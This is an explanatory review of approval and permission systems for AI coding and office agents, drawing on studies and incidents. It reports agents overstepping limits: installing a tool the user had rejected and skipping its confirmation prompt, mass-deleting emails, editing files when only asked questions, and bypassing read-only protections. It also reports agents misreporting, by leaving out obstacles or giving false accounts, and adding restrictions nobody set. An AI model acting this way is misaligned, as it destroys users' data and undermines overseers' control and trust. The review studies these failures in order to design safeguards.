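Claude Code's saved approval for commands is fairly narrow but permanent, while GitHub's covers more but expires sooner. GitHub illustrates its session option with `rm ./this-file.txt`, a command that deletes one file. The option lets Copilot use the approved tool "in any way it thinks is appropriate", so a developer who meant to delete one file could be allowing many other deletions during the same session. A deny rule would still stop them, because GitHub gives deny rules priority over saved approvals.

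Permissions tend to accumulate because products offer to widen them while the user is trying to work, and rarely offer to narrow them. Wang and colleagues call this scope creep. They count only two systems that support narrowing, OpenClaw and the administrator policies in the code editor Cursor. This seems too strict, since Anthropic documents a `/permissions` command that lets Claude Code users view and manage their rules, though users have to remember to open it. Wang and colleagues suggest notifying users when their accumulated approvals have substantially increased what an agent can do, which would at least prompt them to look.

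### Many requests or a hidden reviewer

Michael and Roesner set up new accounts for five commercial agents, gave them access to a test Gmail account or a folder, and repeated the same tasks under each permission setting. They then revoked the access and checked whether each agent had lost it.

The contrast was greatest within ChatGPT. Chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings, and the agent used Gmail without asking. Users who tired of approving each action in chat mode had no intermediate option.

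Claude's chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It sometimes created an email draft without asking the user, even under "Needs approval". The browser's log recorded that the action needed no approval, and Claude's explanation was that the user's instructions implied permission. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026.

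Creating a draft is harmless, and a second question might annoy a user who has just asked for one. But the setting's name implies that the software will ask, and users could prevent the automatic decision only by blocking the tool. They also couldn't tell which other actions the software might approve for them. A fourth setting, such as "ask when unsure", would have let people choose this behavior knowingly.

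Codex was more open about its automated review, which users had to turn on themselves and could turn off at any time. But the setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't leave shell commands to the reviewing model while personally approving every email. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw a task's access to a folder once the user had granted it. New tasks started without that access, but reopening an old task restored it.

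### What inspecting a product can miss

Tests like these can show that a setting doesn't do what its name suggests, but not how many people choose it or whether they understand it. The agents' internal rules are also secret, and their behavior can change from week to week.

Surveys of documentation miss some of the automated checks on agents' actions. Wang and colleagues report that none of the 21 systems they surveyed used a model to check whether an action fits the user's intention. Yet Claude Code's auto mode, which compares actions with what the user has authorized, was already available in April 2026. Such a survey could also easily overlook a hidden reviewer like the one in Claude's chatbot.

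This weakens their argument that people should stay involved because companies had independently settled on human approval as the method that works better. Adoption shows only what companies chose to build, and Anthropic has since made automated review the default in Claude Code. Their other main argument, that some decisions depend on facts only the user knows, is stronger. The instruction to "clean up old branches" is one example. This is a reason to ask the user about missing facts, but not to require approval for every command.

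### Proposals between the extremes

Researchers have proposed ways to reduce approval requests without having a model decide on each action. The 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's review mostly aim for three things: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. None achieves all three. Five combine low effort with predictable enforcement, for example by having a model draft rules from the user's request and an ordinary program apply them. For a flight booking, the rules might allow access to the calendar and one travel site and block everything else.

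The weak point is drafting the rules. Wang and colleagues report that in a test of AgentSpec, a system for writing and enforcing such rules, model-written rules covered only 71% of the restrictions they should have. An ordinary program can enforce those rules reliably, but it can't supply the missing restrictions. People also need to be able to correct the rules later, and only six of the 21 proposals clearly let them change or withdraw a permission after granting it.

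A system called RTBAS asks the user to approve only risky actions. In controlled tests, it stopped every targeted attack and made the agent only 2% less useful. Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted it by April 2026, although Codex does something similar by asking only when an action would go outside the sandbox. Anthropic has reported that letting sandboxed commands run without approval cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%, which suggests that many requests can be eliminated without having a model guess what the user wants.

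## Incidents and tests in which unclear approval led to unintended actions

An agent that guesses what the user wants may also guess that the user has already agreed to it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs one such case from the logs of a university laboratory that used six AI agents for its daily work.

### "Continué"

One of the six agents ran the laboratory's daily operations and could execute any shell command. Its written guidelines were to ask first when uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking". Another agent reviewed its work.

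Six hours before the incident, the lead researcher showed both agents a command-line tool. The operations agent recommended installing it immediately. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined its security or shown a need for it, and the researcher decided not to install it for now. The reviewing agent then messaged the operations agent to stand down, and the operations agent acknowledged the message.

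Later, the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked a routine question about whether there were any insights from that day. The agent correctly reported that the laboratory's software had a configuration problem, then presented the tool as the solution. The researcher replied "continué", a habitual filler that meant "keep talking". The agent wrote that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began the installation in the same turn.

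The installer stopped at its own confirmation prompt, so the agent reran it with an option that skips the prompt. This added 107 components and overwrote the list of the agent's 17 existing skills. The agent then installed a package system-wide, tried to set up a login, and tried to install more software with administrator rights, which the computer blocked. Twelve minutes after the routine question, the researcher asked the agent what it was installing and told it to stop, and it did.

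The reviewing agent found and removed the computer-wide package about 18 hours later. It missed the 107 components and the damaged list, which were found only in a detailed examination days afterwards.

### Where a clear request would have helped

The researcher had to ask what the agent was installing, so they had evidently not understood "continué" as a decision about software. The agent never waited for an answer, so better wording alone would not have helped. It needed to stop after making its case and ask something like "Install this tool from an outside source? You decided against it six hours ago." "Keep talking" would not make sense as an answer to that question. The configuration problem was real, so the researcher might still have said yes, but they would have been knowingly deciding to install the tool.

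A clear request would also have helped later. The installer's prompt was a natural point to involve a person, and approval of one tool doesn't obviously cover 107 components, a change to the whole computer or administrator rights. Asking again each time the agent needed wider access would have meant about four questions in total.

The decision not to install the tool existed only as a message between two agents. The easiest fix, which would have required no questions, was to turn that decision into a deny rule. The program running the agent's commands could then have blocked the installation. Cuadros and Maiga recommend storing refusals this way.

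It is less clear why the agent acted when it did. Cuadros and Maiga suggest that enthusiastic content, such as the forwarded thread, can nudge an agent into acting even when nobody wrote it for that purpose. But this agent was already inclined to install the tool before it received the thread, and one case is not enough to separate the two influences. The agent had worked for about two weeks with the same access and no comparable incident on record, so a short clean record is weak evidence that an agent won't cause an incident later.

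### An instruction to ask and a system that enforces it

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete but do nothing until she approved. It deleted hundreds of emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to end its processes.

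Yue's instruction was clear, and the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent running out of room replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary. The summary apparently left out her instruction. She called trusting the test a "rookie mistake", which *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) also reports. This is her own account, and she was still unsure whether some other instruction to be proactive had played a part.

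Yan cites this case to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. The model processes an instruction to ask for approval as text, like the rest of its input. The instruction works only if it stays in the model's context, the model applies it to the action at hand, and the model correctly judges whether the user has agreed. Yue's instruction probably dropped out of the context. In the laboratory, the agent misjudged whether the user had agreed, much as automated reviewers sometimes mistake a loose instruction for consent.

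With an enforced rule, the program that carries out the agent's actions holds each deletion until the user answers, regardless of what remains in the model's context. If OpenClaw had worked this way, compaction might still have led it to propose deletions too early, but the emails would have stayed in the inbox. Answering hundreds of separate requests would have been tedious, so a single request covering a specific list of emails would have suited this task better.

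After the incident, the agent apologized and reported that it had saved a rule to its memory requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing it. That rule is another instruction, which may last longer in a memory file than in a conversation but could not itself block a deletion.

Enforcement has gaps too, because a program can hold an action for approval only if it recognizes it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 77 reports of a loophole in which rules covered an agent's built-in file tools but not its shell commands. An agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool could use `rm` instead. Instructions can cover requests that are hard to turn into rules, such as leaving alone any email that looks personal. It therefore makes sense to enforce approval for the few actions that would do lasting damage and use instructions for the rest.

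### What 290 reports of file damage can show

The same paper analyzes 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about agents that misused their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks, and 83 describe weaknesses that hadn't yet caused demonstrated harm. Among the reports that make clear whether the user could recover, 40% describe some permanent loss.

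User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. These include the 80 reports involving automatic approval and the 31 involving uninformative requests mentioned earlier, so at least six involved both. In 56 reports, some of which may be among those 105, the model failed to follow an instruction. In 28 of the 56, the instruction had been lost during compaction, as Yue's seems to have been. A more capable model would not be enough to fix this, because it still couldn't follow an instruction that was no longer in its context.

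One report concerns the command `python3 setup.py`. A request to run it looks routine because developers use such scripts to install Python packages, but as with `npm test`, a user who approves it allows any code in the script to run. In another report, a user of the code editor Cursor turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

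These counts can't be converted into rates because nobody knows how many sessions, requests or deletions took place over the same two years. Someone who loses a year of photographs will probably write about it, but a reviewer who refuses a dangerous command has little reason to. Unnoticed damage appears only if a security researcher finds it. The counts also overrepresent products whose users report problems on GitHub, where 205 of the reports came from.

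The reports are therefore more useful for learning how things go wrong than for estimating how often they do, and the figures of 80 and 31 don't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than answering vague requests. If agents with automatic approval carried out ten times as many actions, they would have caused only about a quarter as many reports per action.

The researchers also built a filesystem, YoloFS, that lets the agent work freely but keeps its changes separate until the user accepts them. It requires approval before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes if they spotted the damage. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed the user less often.

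### Finishing the task but breaking the rules

A controlled test can measure the rate of mistakes because the number of opportunities for one is known. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions and transcribing audio, and used seven versions of each. One version stated everything the agent needed to know. The other six left the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. The constraints are the rules about what the agent may do, including which data it may open and what needs approval. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

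| What the task left unclear | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal is unclear, the agent usually doesn't finish, so the user can see that something is wrong. Unclear constraints are harder to notice because the agent can still finish the task. When the constraints were ambiguous, more than half of the runs that finished the task had broken one of them, and a reviewer who checked only the result would have accepted those runs.

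The 4.7% in the last row is less damning than it looks because the task no longer stated the rules the agents broke. A new employee might have broken them too. The ambiguous version is a fairer test, but it was hard because the researchers supplied tools that could reach protected information or act outside the constraints. In one scheduling task, the instructions prohibited clearly secret material but described profile-reading tools as resources for submitting the work. Everyday tasks probably contain fewer such temptations.

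Agents seldom asked what the user meant. Across the six unclear versions, they asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth, NullClaw. The software around a model therefore strongly affects whether the agent asks.

The questions also did little to fix the constraint violations. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question had received a complete answer, the share of fully successful runs would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 33.7% to 36.8% when the constraints were ambiguous. I think agents ask mainly when they are stuck, and an unclear constraint doesn't stop them from working. If so, users can't rely on an agent to notice when it needs permission, and have to state the limits themselves or use software that enforces them.

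### Approvals that appear in a summary

Compaction can also add a permission that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied this with small open-weight models on made-up office and coding tasks. A ledger recorded which actions each agent could take freely, which needed someone's approval and which were forbidden. During each task, the agent wrote a handoff summary, lost its earlier history and continued from the summary alone.

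False approvals were rare. On one set of new tasks, they appeared in 1 of 1,044 summaries by one model and 14 of 1,094 by another. In one case, a colleague approved a rename and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, and the agent went ahead with the rename in two of four runs.

To test whether the false approvals caused such actions, Chu restored each task to the moment of the handoff and reran the rest. Agents took an unauthorized action in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries, in 7 when neutral filler replaced the false claims, and in none when they had the full history instead of a summary. Replacing other sentences with filler made no real difference (25 of 120), so the false claims were probably responsible.

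This evidence is limited, because Chu pooled two sets of runs after seeing the results, and all the improvement came from one model, gpt-oss-20b. In a later set, removing the false claims reduced unauthorized actions only from 17 to 11 of 48 runs, a difference that could be chance. Agents with the full history still took 4 unauthorized actions. For gpt-oss-20b, the estimated rate is roughly three unauthorized actions per 1,000 handoffs. A single user might never see one, but a company with thousands of handoffs a day would. The rate could be lower in ordinary work, because each task included a tempting action that the rules or the ledger didn't allow.

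Summaries also contained invented restrictions, which can lead to unnecessary approval requests. Many of these restrictions seemed to come from a vague line in the agent's instructions: "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence requiring approval only when the rules or the user's request called for it. In one test, the number of runs with an unnecessary request fell from 278 to 112 of 1,920. Agents requested necessary approvals about as often as before, and unauthorized actions didn't change significantly. Clearer instructions can reduce interruptions with little apparent loss of safety, provided that someone has written down every action that needs approval.

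### Questions that agents treat as requests

Some agents act when the user has only asked a question. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each partway through and had a model play the user from that point. Starting from a real session makes it harder for the agent to recognize that it is being tested. In one scenario, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why some code was slow, and never requested a change.

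Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When a user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek answered that it was fully feasible and had already been built. In another session, Kimi K3 noted in its reasoning that the user had asked a question, but decided it "might be inviting a solution" and edited a file.

These counts came from a model judge and probably overstate the problem. A person who checked ten of its verdicts disagreed with three, and in all three the agent had edited only comments or documents. Lim and Neo adjusted for how they chose the ten and estimated that a person would agree with about 55% of the sessions the judge flagged. That would reduce Kimi K3's 31 to about 17, though ten checks are too few for a precise correction. Some people who ask why their code is slow also want the agent to fix it, and they can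 usually undo an edit. Still, an agent can answer the question and offer to make the change, which the user can accept with one word.

Lim and Neo also tested the effect of a written prohibition. In a second scenario, the agent needed to edit a read-only file. The three models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, perhaps because they took it for a fault. Lim and Neo then added a project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. Two of the models stopped bypassing the protection completely, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions. A clear instruction can evidently work very well, but its effect depends on the model, and a user may not know in advance how theirs will respond.

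### Obstacles missing from the report

Reviewers who check an agent's work after a run of steps often rely on the agent's own account of what happened. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to the system card, OpenAI's report on the models' abilities and risks, both performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended. However, they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

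Omissions like this give a reviewer less reason to trust a report that mentions no obstacles. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and meets a serious obstacle in 100 of them. If it mentions 90 of the obstacles, 910 reports mention none, and about 1% of those leave one out. If it mentions only 60, 940 reports mention none, and about 4% of those leave one out. Reading the reports more carefully wouldn't reveal the missing obstacles.

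Agents' reports have been unreliable for some time. In the collection of file-damage reports, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, and gave a false account in another 11%.

Training agents to persist may make this worse. OpenAI had earlier canceled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. That model had become better at finishing tasks, but it was less reliable at explaining what it had done and could continue without asking for permission. The company's head of safety systems said it was difficult to balance staying within limits with pushing through obstacles.

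Part of the solution doesn't depend on the model. The program that runs an agent's commands can detect which ones failed and could list them next to the agent's report. But agents run into many harmless errors, so reviewers would soon skip a complete list too. Showing only the failures that affected the result would be more useful, though an ordinary program can't always identify them.
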